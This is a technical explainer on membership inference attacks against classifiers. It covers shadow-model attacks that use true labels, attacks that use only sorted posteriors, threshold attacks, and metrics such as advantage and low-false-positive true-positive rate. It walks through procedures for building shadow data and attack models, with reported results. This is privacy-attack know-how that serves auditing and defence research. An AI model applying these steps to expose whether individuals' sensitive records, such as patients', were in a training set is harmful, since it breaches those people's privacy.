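# Shadow-Model Membership Inference: Attacks on Sorted Posteriors and Attacks That Also Use the True Label

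## What membership inference is and how attacks are scored

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine, from a trained machine-learning model's behaviour, whether a particular record was in the model's training data. Records in that data are the model's members, and all others are non-members. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, carried out the first study of such attacks on classifiers, which are models that assign inputs to classes. Their attacker trains imitations, called shadow models, of the model under attack (the target model). The attacker chooses the shadow models' training data, so he knows their members and can learn how a model's output on members tends to differ from its output on non-members.

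Some attacks of this kind use only the probabilities that the target model returns, sorted by size, while others also use the record's true label, meaning its class in the dataset. An owner who tests a model with only the weaker kind of attack could release a model that leaks membership information.

### What a classifier returns

Suppose a hospital has a classifier that takes a patient's record at admission and predicts whether the stay will be short, medium or long. For each record it returns three probabilities that add up to 1, known as the posterior vector. For one patient the vector might be:

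short 0.10, medium 0.85, long 0.05

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, here "medium". If the patient had a medium stay, the true label is "medium" and the true-label probability, written p_y, is 0.85. If the stay was long, the prediction was wrong and p_y is 0.05.

Training starts from a model whose internal numbers, or weights, are more or less arbitrary. The training software runs labeled records through the model and adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which should reduce a penalty. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the record's label. Reducing the loss on a record therefore means raising the probability of its label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 3.0 when p_y is 0.05 and 0.16 when p_y is 0.85.

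Some of that rise comes from general patterns, such as older patients staying longer, and weights that capture these patterns improve predictions for every patient. The rest comes from details of the record, such as an unusual pair of drugs that the model associates with a medium stay because one patient in the training data had both. Non-members benefit only from the general patterns. If the developers had left our patient out of the training data, the model might have output 0.25, 0.60, 0.15, which is the same prediction with less confidence. A model is overfitted when it fits so much of this detail that it does much better on its training data than on new data.

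In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly on a large table of electronic health records. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so each patient's record was used to train about 100 models and left out of about 100. They then tested, for each record, whether the two groups of models gave significantly different probabilities. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, they found a significant difference on 93.5% of training records. The figure was 3.6% for a neural network and 0.8% for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The researchers had tuned every model to do well on new patients, so careless training doesn't explain these results. The test compares about 100 models with about 100 others, whereas an attacker has only one target model, so 93.5% is not the share of patients an attacker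 could identify.

### What the attacker can do, and why membership can be sensitive

Shokri and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who can send the target model a record and read the posterior vector it returns, but can't inspect the weights. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was in the training set.

That can still be a breach. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a model that predicts when a patient will leave hospital. An attacker with some data about a person could use the model to establish that the person was in the training set, and therefore visited one of the hospitals involved during the period the data covers. The ICO sees less risk when the training set is a large part of the general population, and a possibly serious risk when it consists of patients with dementia or HIV. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London,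 reports a similar case from the computer scientist Ben Glocker, in which a model predicts from blood tests how well a cancer immunotherapy will work. An attacker who finds that someone was in its training set learns that the person has cancer.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, doubt that this amounts to much in practice. They argue that an attacker can be certain of a person's hidden attribute only if the training set covers the whole population, because otherwise the matching record might belong to somebody else, and that membership in such a training set is no secret. This seems right for an attacker who wants to fill in an unknown field of a record. It has less force in the immunotherapy case, where membership is the secret, and Jebreel and colleagues grant that revealing someone's presence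 in a dataset from, say, an addiction programme can violate their privacy without any further inference.

### Three things called a label

The word "label" has three meanings in this literature, and papers don't always say which one they intend.

- The true label is the class the record has in the dataset, whatever the model predicts.
- The predicted label is the class to which the model gives the highest probability.
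- The membership label is "in" or "out", the thing the attacker is trying to guess.

If a patient had a long stay, the model predicts "medium", and the patient's record was in the training data, then the record's true label is "long", its predicted label is "medium" and its membership label is "in".

The "label" in "label-only attack" is the predicted label, which is easy to confuse with the true label. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase for an attacker who sees the target's predicted label but no probabilities. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) calls the same setting "decision-based". Such an attacker normally knows the true label too, and needs it to tell whether the model classified the record correctly. An attacker with sorted posteriors, by contrast, has the probabilities but not the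 true label. The closest established term for that is "blind" membership inference, which *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) applies to attackers who see the full vector but lack the true label.

### Scoring an attack

Researchers usually describe the test as a game. In the version in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to draw a record from the training set or from fresh data of the same kind. The attacker receives the record and its true label, may query the model, and must guess which source the record came from. This standard game therefore gives an advantage to attacks that use the label, since attacks on sorted posteriors ignore it.

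Suppose an attacker is given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and predicts that 800 of the members and 300 of the non-members are members.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of members declared members | 800/1,000 = 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-members declared members | 300/1,000 = 0.30 |
| Precision | Share of records declared members that are members | 800/1,100 = 0.73 |
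| Balanced accuracy | Share of correct guesses when half the records are members | 1,500/2,000 = 0.75 |
| Advantage | Balanced accuracy minus 0.5 | 0.25 |

Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. This definition of advantage comes from *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2021), and all advantages quoted from here on use it. Some papers use a figure twice as large. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1, which equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. By that definition, the attacker in the table has an advantage of 0.50, which has to be halved for comparison with advantages in the 2021 paper.

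Precision needs some care too, because it depends on how common members are among the records the attacker tries. Jebreel and colleagues use this formula, where p is the share of members, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

With p at one half, the example attack has a precision of 0.73. With p at 10%, which Jebreel and colleagues consider generous to the attacker, its precision falls to 0.23, so more than three in four of the records it labels as members are not members. They count an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95%, which at p = 10% requires a true-positive rate at least 171 times the false-positive rate. Shokri and colleagues report precision on test sets that are half members, so their figures would be lower for a population in which members are rare.

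The last measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker labels a record a member if its score passes a threshold. The evaluator raises the threshold until only a small fixed share of non-members passes, then calculates the share of members that still pass. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the evaluator in the example would let through one of the thousand non-members. If 12 members also passed, the true-positive rate would be 1.2%. Carlini and colleagues favour a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower, while *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses 1%.

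*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends balanced accuracy when false alarms and misses are about equally serious. For audits, it recommends the low-false-positive measure, because an average can hide a few badly exposed records. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that aggregate scores for medical models could severely understate the risk to individual patients.

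### The correctness baseline

The simplest attack on a classifier ignores the probabilities. The attacker declares a record a member if the predicted label matches the true label, and a non-member otherwise. The attack goes back to Yeom and colleagues, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues call it the "gap attack".

A model's owner can work out how well the attack does without running it. Let a_R be the model's accuracy on its training data and a_E its accuracy on test data.

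1. On members, the attacker is right whenever the model is right, which happens with frequency a_R.
2. On non-members, the attacker is right whenever the model is wrong, which happens with frequency 1 − a_E.
3. Half the test records are members, so the balanced accuracy is the average of the two, (1 + a_R − a_E)/2.

The generalization gap, g, is a_R − a_E. The baseline's balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + g)/2, and its advantage is g/2, or g on the scale Yeom and colleagues use. This is an estimate, because the non-members in a given evaluation may be slightly easier or harder than the test data, but Li and colleagues found it quite accurate in their experiments.

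Shokri and colleagues had a commercial Google service train a classifier on Texas hospital stays to predict which of 100 procedures was a patient's main one. Its training accuracy was 0.668 and its test accuracy 0.517, so g is 0.151. The correctness baseline has a balanced accuracy of about 0.576 and an advantage of about 0.076. It correctly identifies 66.8% of members but also labels 51.7% of non-members as members, so its precision on a balanced set is 0.56. Shokri and colleagues' shadow-model attack on this classifier reached a precision of 0.657, so the classifier's probabilities evidently held some information about membership beyond whether the prediction was right.

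As Li and Zhang point out, the baseline can't separate a member from a non-member when the model classifies both correctly. Its false-positive rate equals the model's test accuracy, so it wrongly labels more non-members as members when the model is more accurate. It also has no adjustable threshold, so the attacker can't keep only the guesses most likely to be right.

The gap also doesn't reliably show how much a model leaks. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) trained image classifiers of a single design with different kinds of random alterations to the training images. They attacked each classifier with a strong shadow-model attack from Carlini and colleagues and measured the share of members it found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With unaltered images, the gap was 23 percentage points and the attack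 found 19.56% of members. With every type of alteration combined, the gap shrank to 6 points and the attack found 0.18%. With mirroring alone, however, the gap widened to 26 points while the attack found only 4.52%. The correctness baseline would rank the mirrored model as the leakiest of the three, even though the shadow-model attack found less than a quarter of the share of members that it found with unaltered images.

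Yeom and colleagues had already shown that a model can leak membership with hardly any gap, although their demonstration needs a dishonest trainer. For every training record, the trainer adds artificial records derived from the real one with secret keys. An accomplice who knows the keys can rebuild the artificial records for any person and check whether the model returns the planted labels. The networks they trained this way revealed membership while losing very little accuracy. For ordinary training, g/2 is best read as a lower bound, because an attacker who knows the true label can get at least that advantage with one query per record.

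An attacker who doesn't know the true label can't run the correctness check, because sorted posteriors show how confident the model is in its top class but not whether that class is the right one.

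## How the original shadow-model attack uses the true label

The first shadow-model attack, by Shokri and colleagues, is label-aware. The attacker needs the record's true label as well as the target's posterior vector, because the label determines which of several attack models classifies the vector.

### Building the attack and running it

Suppose the attacker targets the hospital classifier that predicts a short, medium or long stay. He has 20,000 similar records from other patients and knows how long each patient stayed. He then takes these steps.

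1. **Split the data.** For each of k shadow models, he draws a training set and a held-out set of the same size, with no record in both. Sets for different shadow models may overlap.
2. **Train the shadow models.** He uses the target's algorithm and structure if he knows them. If a commercial service built the target, he can use the same service without knowing how it works.
3. **Query the shadow models.** He sends each one its own training records and marks the outputs "in", then sends its held-out records and marks those outputs "out".
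4. **Store the results.** Each row holds a true label, a posterior vector and a mark, for example: medium; 0.10, 0.85, 0.05; in.
5. **Divide the rows by true label.** Here that gives three groups.
6. **Train one attack model on each group.** It takes a posterior vector and returns the probability that the record was "in".

Shokri and colleagues assume that the attacker's records don't overlap with the target's training data. They regard this as the worst case for the attacker and expect the attack to do better if some records are in both.

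With ten shadow models and 1,000 records in each training set, the attacker has 20,000 rows. If half the patients had short stays, 30% medium and 20% long, the three attack models would have about 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 rows. If the target had 100 classes, each attack model would have an average of only 200 rows. More shadow models produce more rows, and Shokri and colleagues say they make the attack more accurate. They also require more computation, which *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) describes as a practical limit on shadow-model attacks against large models, although *ML-Leaks* (2018) had already cut the number of shadow models to one.

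Running the attack takes one query. The attacker sends the patient's record to the target and gives the returned posterior vector to the attack model for the patient's true label. Say the target returns 0.10, 0.85, 0.05. If the patient had a medium stay, the vector goes to the "medium" attack model. A p_y of 0.85 is more common among members than non-members, so this model might output a membership probability of 0.7. If the patient had a long stay, the same vector goes to the "long" attack model. Now p_y is 0.05, which is rare for a record the target trained on, so this model might output 0.1.

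Summaries of the attack sometimes get this step wrong. In the university lecture notes *CY 7790, Lecture 15*, Kvitca and Shafi (2021) describe an attacker who chooses the attack model by the class the target predicts. The original paper describes one attack model "for each output class of the target model", which can be read that way, but its procedure divides the rows by true label. The posterior vector already shows the predicted class, so choosing by predicted class would add no information and the attack would be label-free. In the example, the attacker would use the "medium" attack model for both patients and get the same answer for each.

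### What the label adds to the vector

Shokri and colleagues train a separate attack model for each class because the distribution of the target's outputs depends heavily on the record's true class. In the hospital example, short stays might be easy to predict, so that even non-members often get a p_y of 0.9. Long stays might be hard to predict, so that a p_y of 0.9 is unusual unless the record was in the training data. An attacker who applied the same standard to both classes would wrongly label many short-stay patients as members and miss many long-stay members. Separate attack models can learn a different standard for each class.

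The label also shows which entry of the vector is p_y. Every row in the "medium" group comes from a patient with a medium stay, so p_y is always the second number. The attack model can learn how high p_y tends to be for members. It can also use whether p_y is the largest of the three numbers, which shows whether the target classified the record correctly.

The other entries can also help because they stay in a fixed order. If the target tends to confuse long stays with medium ones on new patients, the attack can treat a "long" record with 0.30 on "medium" differently from one with 0.30 on "short". Shokri and colleagues report that targets misclassify members and non-members into different classes, and that their attack can exploit this even when the target returns only its predicted label.

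To explain why the attack works, they compare members and non-members on two properties of the target's output. One is accuracy, which an attacker can check only with the true label. The other is uncertainty, which they measure as normalized entropy, where n is the number of classes and p_i the probability of class i:

uncertainty = −(1/log n) × Σ p_i log p_i

Uncertainty is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same share. The patient whose vector was 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 as a member has an uncertainty of 0.47. As a non-member, the patient would have had the vector 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 and an uncertainty of 0.85. Sorting the entries doesn't change the uncertainty, so an attacker with sorted posteriors can calculate it just as well. The original attack therefore uses this measure together with information that an attacker without the true label lacks.

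It is less clear how much a separate standard for each class helps. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) recasts the attack as a threshold that depends only on the label. Such a threshold accounts for some classes being harder than others, but not for a hard record in an easy class.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, used simple thresholds instead of neural networks and found that class-specific thresholds consistently beat a single one. Carlini and colleagues found that class-specific thresholds improved neither balanced accuracy nor the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates. The only gain was 2% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in a score that averages over all possible thresholds. They compared attacks on models that generalize well, which may partly explain the different result, since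 an overfitted model can vary more in how it treats its classes. Attackers can therefore use the label more safely to locate p_y than to set the threshold.

### Where the shadow data comes from

The steps above assume the attacker has thousands of suitable records. Shokri and colleagues offer three ways to get them. The most elaborate uses the target model to generate records, on the theory that inputs the target classifies with high confidence should resemble its training data. The attacker needs to know only the format of a record. He picks a class c, say "long", and searches for a record of that class by hill climbing, making random changes and keeping those that help.

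1. He fills in a record at random and asks the target for the probability of c.
2. He changes k randomly chosen features of the best record so far and queries the target again.
3. If the probability of c is at least as high as before, the new record becomes the best one. Otherwise he rejects it.
4. After a run of rejections he halves k, down to a fixed minimum. The search thus begins with large jumps and narrows to small adjustments.
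5. Whenever he accepts a record for which c is the top class and its probability exceeds a set minimum, he keeps that record with a chance equal to the probability. If he keeps it, the search is over and the record enters the shadow data with label c. If not, he goes back to step 2.
6. If he reaches a maximum number of rounds without keeping a record, the search has failed.

They tried this on shopping records with 600 yes/no features, one for each product a customer might have bought, and 100 classes of shopping style. They started with k at 128, halved it after ten rejections in a row, and stopped at 4. The minimum probability was 0.2, twenty times what each class would get from an even split. The records they kept had an average probability of 0.24. Each took 156 queries on average, so 30,000 records required about 4.7 million queries, which would be expensive on a service that charges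 per query.

Shokri and colleagues point out that the attacker selects both the training records and the held-out records for high confidence. The attack model therefore has to learn what separates confidently classified members from confidently classified non-members, rather than just recognise confident predictions. The synthetic records have no true label of their own, so the shadow models learn the target's predicted label. The attacker uses the true label only when testing a real record.

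The search can fail when the space of possible inputs is too large to explore, and the paper gives high-resolution images as an example. It also has trouble with classes that are rare in the target's training data. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to get more records from each successful search. Once the attacker finds a confidently classified record, he samples more records from the region around it and gives them all the same label.

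A second method uses statistics about the population. An attacker who knows how common each value of each feature is can draw every feature independently, and then needs to query the target only once, for the record he is testing. Shokri and colleagues generated 187,300 shopping records this way. Independent draws ignore how features are related, so a synthetic patient could have a combination of diagnoses that no real patient would have. Truex and colleagues suggest using any relationships the attacker knows, such as how often two diseases occur together.

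In the third method, the attacker has real data that resembles the target's but is somewhat inaccurate. To simulate this, Shokri and colleagues took records of the places that people had visited and replaced 10% or 20% of the features with random values. This method also requires only one query to the target. Attacks built with data from each of the three methods did better than guessing against models trained by Google's service.

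Any label-aware attacker needs shadow data for every class he wants to test. In the original design, a class with no shadow records would leave its attack model with no training rows. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) tested this problem with LiRA, a newer shadow-model attack by Carlini and colleagues that calibrates its test for each record. The researchers removed one class at a time from the shadow models' training data and then attacked records of that class. LiRA did no better than a single threshold for all records. A shadow model trained without examples of a class gives that class a probability of about zero, so almost any p_y from the target model looks high by comparison, and the attacker labels non-members as members.

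### Results on CIFAR images

Shokri and colleagues trained some of their target models themselves, which let them vary the amount of training data. They used two standard collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, such as airplanes and cats, with 6,000 images each, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 600 each. The targets were simple convolutional networks, which are neural networks designed for images. Each had two convolutional layers and a final hidden layer of 128 units. The attacker trained 100 shadow models for each dataset.

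The precision of the attack varied from class to class, so the results are medians over classes.

| Dataset | Training images, smallest to largest set | Median precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500; 5,000; 10,000; 15,000 | 0.78; 0.74; 0.72; 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,600; 10,520; 19,920; 29,540 | 1; 1; 0.98; 0.97 |

Recall was almost 1 throughout, so the attack found nearly every member, and nearly all its errors were non-members that it classified as members. With full recall on a balanced test set, a precision of 0.71 (CIFAR-10) corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 41%, and a precision of 0.97 (CIFAR-100) to about 3%. If only one in ten of the records tested were members, precision would fall to about 0.21 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on CIFAR-100.

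These targets were heavily overfitted. Even with the largest training sets, their test accuracy was only 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100, so the correctness baseline would also have done well. Its precision on a balanced set is a_R/(a_R + a_E), which is at most 0.625 when test accuracy is 0.6 and 0.83 when it is 0.2. The shadow-model attack beat both limits, so it used more than whether the prediction was correct. But the near-perfect CIFAR-100 results come from a model that misclassified four out of five new images, so they are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a model that anybody would want to deploy.

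The number of images per class explains only part of the difference between the datasets. The attack's median precision was 0.78 on CIFAR-10 with 250 images per class, but 0.98 on CIFAR-100 with about 200. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to store more about its training data to tell the classes apart, and that it also gives the attacker more output values to use. They add that the CIFAR-100 model was more overfitted, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

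The paper states that each model's training and test sets were the same size, and that the target's data did not overlap with the shadow models' data. Under those conditions, the target in the largest CIFAR-100 run would have used 59,080 of the 60,000 images, leaving 920 for all 100 shadow models. At least one of the conditions can't have held in that run. Any overlap would have made the attack easier. The smallest CIFAR-100 run, which had a median precision of 1, doesn't have this problem.

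### One attack model with the label as an input

Later researchers replaced the collection of attack models with a single model that takes the true label as an input. In *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy*, Long, Bindschaedler and Gunter (2017) set out to reproduce the original attack with a single network that receives the record's features, its true label and the posterior vector. The original paper is ambiguous about whether the attack model receives the features. It describes the input as a labeled record together with a prediction vector, but the rows in its training procedure contain only the label, the vector and the membership mark.

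Long and colleagues trained 20 shadow models and attacked networks that sorted shoppers into ten groups. They assumed that the attacker knows the 2,000 candidate records from which the owner drew a training set of 1,000. The attack had an accuracy of 0.668, precision of 0.639 and recall of 0.85.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, give their attack network the true label as a one-hot code, a list with one entry per class that is all zeros except for a 1 at the true label, so "medium" becomes 0, 1, 0. One part of the network processes the posterior vector, another processes the code, and a third combines the results and outputs the probability of membership. They trained the network on known members of the target's own training set (25,000 out of 50,000 for CIFAR-100) instead of on shadow models, because they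 were testing a defence and wanted a strong attack. An attacker without such knowledge could train the same network on shadow-model outputs.

Li and colleagues call the single-model attack by Long and colleagues "essentially equivalent" to the per-class design, since a network that receives the label can adjust to each class. Such a network could learn to do this, but it may be harder than training per-class models. In a per-class attack model, p_y is always in the same position, whereas a single network must learn, for every class, to match the 1 in the label's code to the corresponding entry of the vector. But the single network can learn from all the rows at once.

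The published results for single attack models are surprisingly weak. The table compares them with the correctness baseline, (1 + g)/2.

| Target model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correctness baseline | Single attack model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping, 10 classes (Long and colleagues) | 100% | 64.3% | 67.8% | 66.8% |
| Shopping, 100 classes (Nasr and colleagues) | 100% | 80.1% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
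| Texas hospital stays (Nasr and colleagues) | 81.6% | 51.9% | 64.9% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet (Nasr and colleagues) | 99% | 44.7% | 77.2% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet (Nasr and colleagues) | 100% | 70.6% | 64.7% | 54.5% |

AlexNet and DenseNet are image classifier designs. In four of the five cases, an attacker would apparently have done better with the baseline.

Part of the explanation is that Nasr and colleagues score their attack by averaging the probability that the attack model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting correct guesses. An attack model that gave 0.55 to the right answer every time would score 55%, even though all its guesses were correct. This explanation doesn't apply to Long and colleagues' attack, but that attack falls short of the baseline by only one percentage point. Song and Mittal offer a more general reason. Attack networks can underestimate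 leakage when researchers make poor choices of settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate. A poor score from a label-aware network is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and an owner who gets one should at least compare it with g/2.

Long and colleagues raised accuracy from 0.668 to 0.853 on the same targets by tailoring the attack to each record. For each record, they trained five shadow models with it and five without, averaged the posterior vectors in each group, and checked which average was closer to the target's output. The attacker still needs the true label, because he has to put the labeled record into the shadow models' training data, but he no longer gives the label to an attack model.

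Attacks with far more access to the target also use the one-hot label. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr give the attacker the target's weights. Their attack network receives the one-hot label along with the target's output, loss, internal activations and gradients, which show how training on the record would change each weight. Against a public DenseNet model with 82% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, this attack was 74.3% accurate, compared with 54.5% for an attacker who had only the model's outputs. The researchers attribute the improvement to the gradients, which an attacker can't calculate without the true label.

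*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, from October 2026, still uses the original design as a point of comparison for an attack that measures a small device's power consumption during a prediction. This attack needs neither the probabilities nor the predicted label, but the researchers assume that the attacker knows the record's true label.

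## How an attack works on sorted posteriors alone

The original attack needs the true label of every record it tests. Salem, Zhang and colleagues dropped that requirement in *ML-Leaks*. In their top-three attack, the attacker trains one shadow model and one attack model, whose only input is the three largest probabilities in the posterior vector, in descending order.

### Building the attack and running it

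The attacker trains and queries the shadow model as in the original attack, using half of his labeled records for training and holding out the other half. He then sorts each posterior vector from largest to smallest and keeps the top three entries, or both entries if there are only two classes. He trains one attack model on all the resulting vectors instead of dividing them by true label. Salem and colleagues used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

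To test a record, the attacker queries the target model once, sorts the returned posteriors in the same way, and gives the three largest to the attack model.

The hospital patient's vector is short 0.10, medium 0.85, long 0.05, so after sorting, the attack model receives 0.85, 0.10, 0.05. Suppose 1,000 of its training rows were very close to this one. In 800 of them, the shadow model's top class was the true label, and 560 of those 800 were members. In the other 200, the top class was wrong, and only 20 were members. The attack model can't distinguish the two groups, so its best estimate of the membership probability for every such record is 580/1,000, or 0.58. It therefore classifies the patient as a member whether the stay was medium or long. An attacker who knew the label could have estimated 560/800, or 0.70, for a medium stay and 20/200, or 0.10, for a long one.

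### What sorting removes and what it gains

Sorting removes the class names, so the attack model can't tell which of the patient's three probabilities is p_y. It also can't adjust for some classes being harder than others, or use the target's tendency to confuse particular classes. It can still use the target's confidence in its top class and, in part, how the target spreads the remaining probability. If the target predicted one of 100 procedures instead of one of three lengths of stay, the attacker would also discard the 97 smallest probabilities.

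With two classes, the sorted vector is p and 1 − p, so the attack model effectively receives one number. That can still be enough to infer membership if the target is badly overfitted. *Salem paper attacks*, an online notebook with working code, trains a two-class target on 250 artificial records with 300 features each. The target classifies all its training records correctly but only 44.8% of new ones, which is worse than guessing. The correctness baseline would have a balanced accuracy of 0.776 here, while the attack on sorted posteriors reaches 0.868. The target is much more confident on members, and its confidence reveals more about membership than whether its predictions are right.

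This attack loses some information, but the attack model can learn from all the rows at once, which helps most when the target has many classes. The input also has the same length for any target with at least three classes, so the attacker can train the shadow model on an unrelated dataset with a different number of classes.

Sorting may also make the pattern easier to learn. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons*, argue that how the probabilities rank matters more for membership than which class each one belongs to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, compared sorted with unsorted vectors in a related attack. Their attacker queries a model before and after its owner deletes a record and retrains, then tries to tell from the two posterior vectors whether a given record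 was the one deleted. The attack did clearly better on sorted vectors. Neither version used the true label, so the result is evidence for sorting only when the attacker lacks the label.

### When the label is unavailable

Salem and colleagues say that the label can be hard to obtain, for example in biomedical settings. They say this to motivate another of their attacks, which uses no shadow model, but it applies equally to the top-three attack. Hui and colleagues give the example of EyePACS, a collection of eye photographs, where deciding whether an image shows disease may take a trained ophthalmologist. In the hospital example, an attacker might have a patient's admission record without knowing how long the patient stayed.

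The argument is weaker for other tasks. Anyone can label a photograph of a cat, and an attacker who obtained a record from a leaked dataset probably has its label too. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* notes that most studies since the original attack have assumed that the attacker has both the full vector and the true label. A model's owner has all the training labels, so there is no practical reason to leave them out of a test.

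The top-three attack still requires labeled data to train the shadow model, and only the record under test can be unlabeled. This is realistic if, for example, the attacker has a public set of diagnosed eye images and one undiagnosed image of the person he is interested in.

### The comparison with the original attack

Salem and colleagues compared the top-three attack with the original attack on eight datasets. They divided each dataset into four equal parts, two for training and testing the shadow model and two for the target. On CIFAR-100, this gave each model 15,000 training images. The original attack, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack models, had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94. The top-three attack, with one shadow model and one attack model, had a precision and recall of 0.95.

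Its results on other tasks varied widely. The table gives some figures from the *ML-Leaks* conference slides. Adult contains census records, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Purchase is the shopping data, which the researchers grouped into different numbers of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
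| Purchase | 2 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Purchase | 10 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Purchase | 100 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

These are probably averages over members and non-members, rather than precision and recall for members alone. For some attacks with mismatched shadow data, the same slides list a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.50. If these were for members alone, an attack on a test set with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would correctly identify 500 members but mislabel 1,500 non-members, more than the set contains. An attack model that gave every record the same answer would average exactly 0.25 and 0.50 over the two classes. If this reading is right, the recall column is the balanced accuracy, and the attack on MNIST was barely better than guessing.

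The attack was strongest where the target was most overfitted. On Adult, the gap between training and test accuracy was 2 percentage points and the attack failed, while on CIFAR-100 the gap was 78 points. To vary overfitting directly, the researchers trained models on Purchase and on location data for 10 to 100 passes through the training set, and the attack improved with more passes.

The CIFAR-100 comparison doesn't show whether the true label is useful, because the two attacks differ in other ways too. The second attack omits the label, but it also uses one shadow model instead of 10, one attack model instead of 100, and three probabilities as input instead of 100. Removing the label could have weakened the attack while pooling the rows to train one attack model strengthened it. Isolating the label's effect would require running the single attack model with and without the label on the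 same outputs.

The target model also left little room for the two attacks to differ. Its training accuracy was 78 points higher than its test accuracy, so the correctness baseline already reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.89 without any shadow model. Jebreel and colleagues put the target's test accuracy at about 22%, compared with 96% for the best published CIFAR-100 model. Two attacks that both score around 0.95 against a model this poor could differ much more against a good one.

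In *ML-Leaks*, Salem and colleagues varied the number of shadow models from 1 to 10 on four datasets and saw no significant change in the top-three attack's precision or recall. The extra shadow models are therefore probably unnecessary for this design, but they could still matter for the original one, where each attack model is trained on only a fraction of the rows. The researchers also varied the number of posteriors on four datasets. This made little difference on most of them, though three posteriors generally worked best, especially on MNIST.

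The shadow model doesn't have to copy the target exactly. A shadow model with half the target's batch size, hidden units and regularization gave a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83 on the 100-class Purchase task, slightly below the figures in the table. One with double the target's settings gave 0.82 and 0.80. For an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the target is, Salem and colleagues trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same shadow data and pooled their outputs to train one attack model. Against a neural network, this did about as well as knowing the target's type. Against a random forest, precision fell from 1.0 to 0.94 and recall from 1.0 to 0.93.

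### Attacks with no shadow model

The simplest attack in *ML-Leaks* uses only the target's largest posterior and declares a record a member if that value is above a threshold. The attacker doesn't train a model and needs neither labels nor records similar to the target's training data. They can also use the entropy of the posteriors, which Shokri and colleagues use to measure uncertainty, and declare a record a member if the entropy is below a threshold.

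The difficulty is choosing the threshold without any known members or non-members. Salem and colleagues found no fixed value, such as 0.5, that worked on every dataset, so they set it from random inputs:

1. The attacker generates 1,000 meaningless inputs. For images he draws every pixel at random, and for yes/no features he flips a coin for each one.
2. He sends them to the target and notes the largest posterior for each.
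3. He sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the random inputs lies above it. A share of 10% worked well on most of the datasets.

If 10% of random patient records had a largest posterior above 0.80, the threshold would be 0.80, and the attacker would call the patient whose largest posterior is 0.85 a member. If the developers had left the patient out of the training data, the largest posterior would have been 0.60, and the attacker would have called the patient a non-member. The researchers didn't use this method on the Adult dataset or on a set of newsgroup posts because it was unclear what range the random features should have.

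The AUC measures the signal separately from the threshold. It is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The largest posterior had an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets, and entropy did almost as well. According to the slides, the attack had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 1.00 with thresholds from random inputs, apparently on CIFAR-100. On a balanced test set, this corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 14% and a balanced accuracy of 0.93, close to the 0.95 of the top-three attack.

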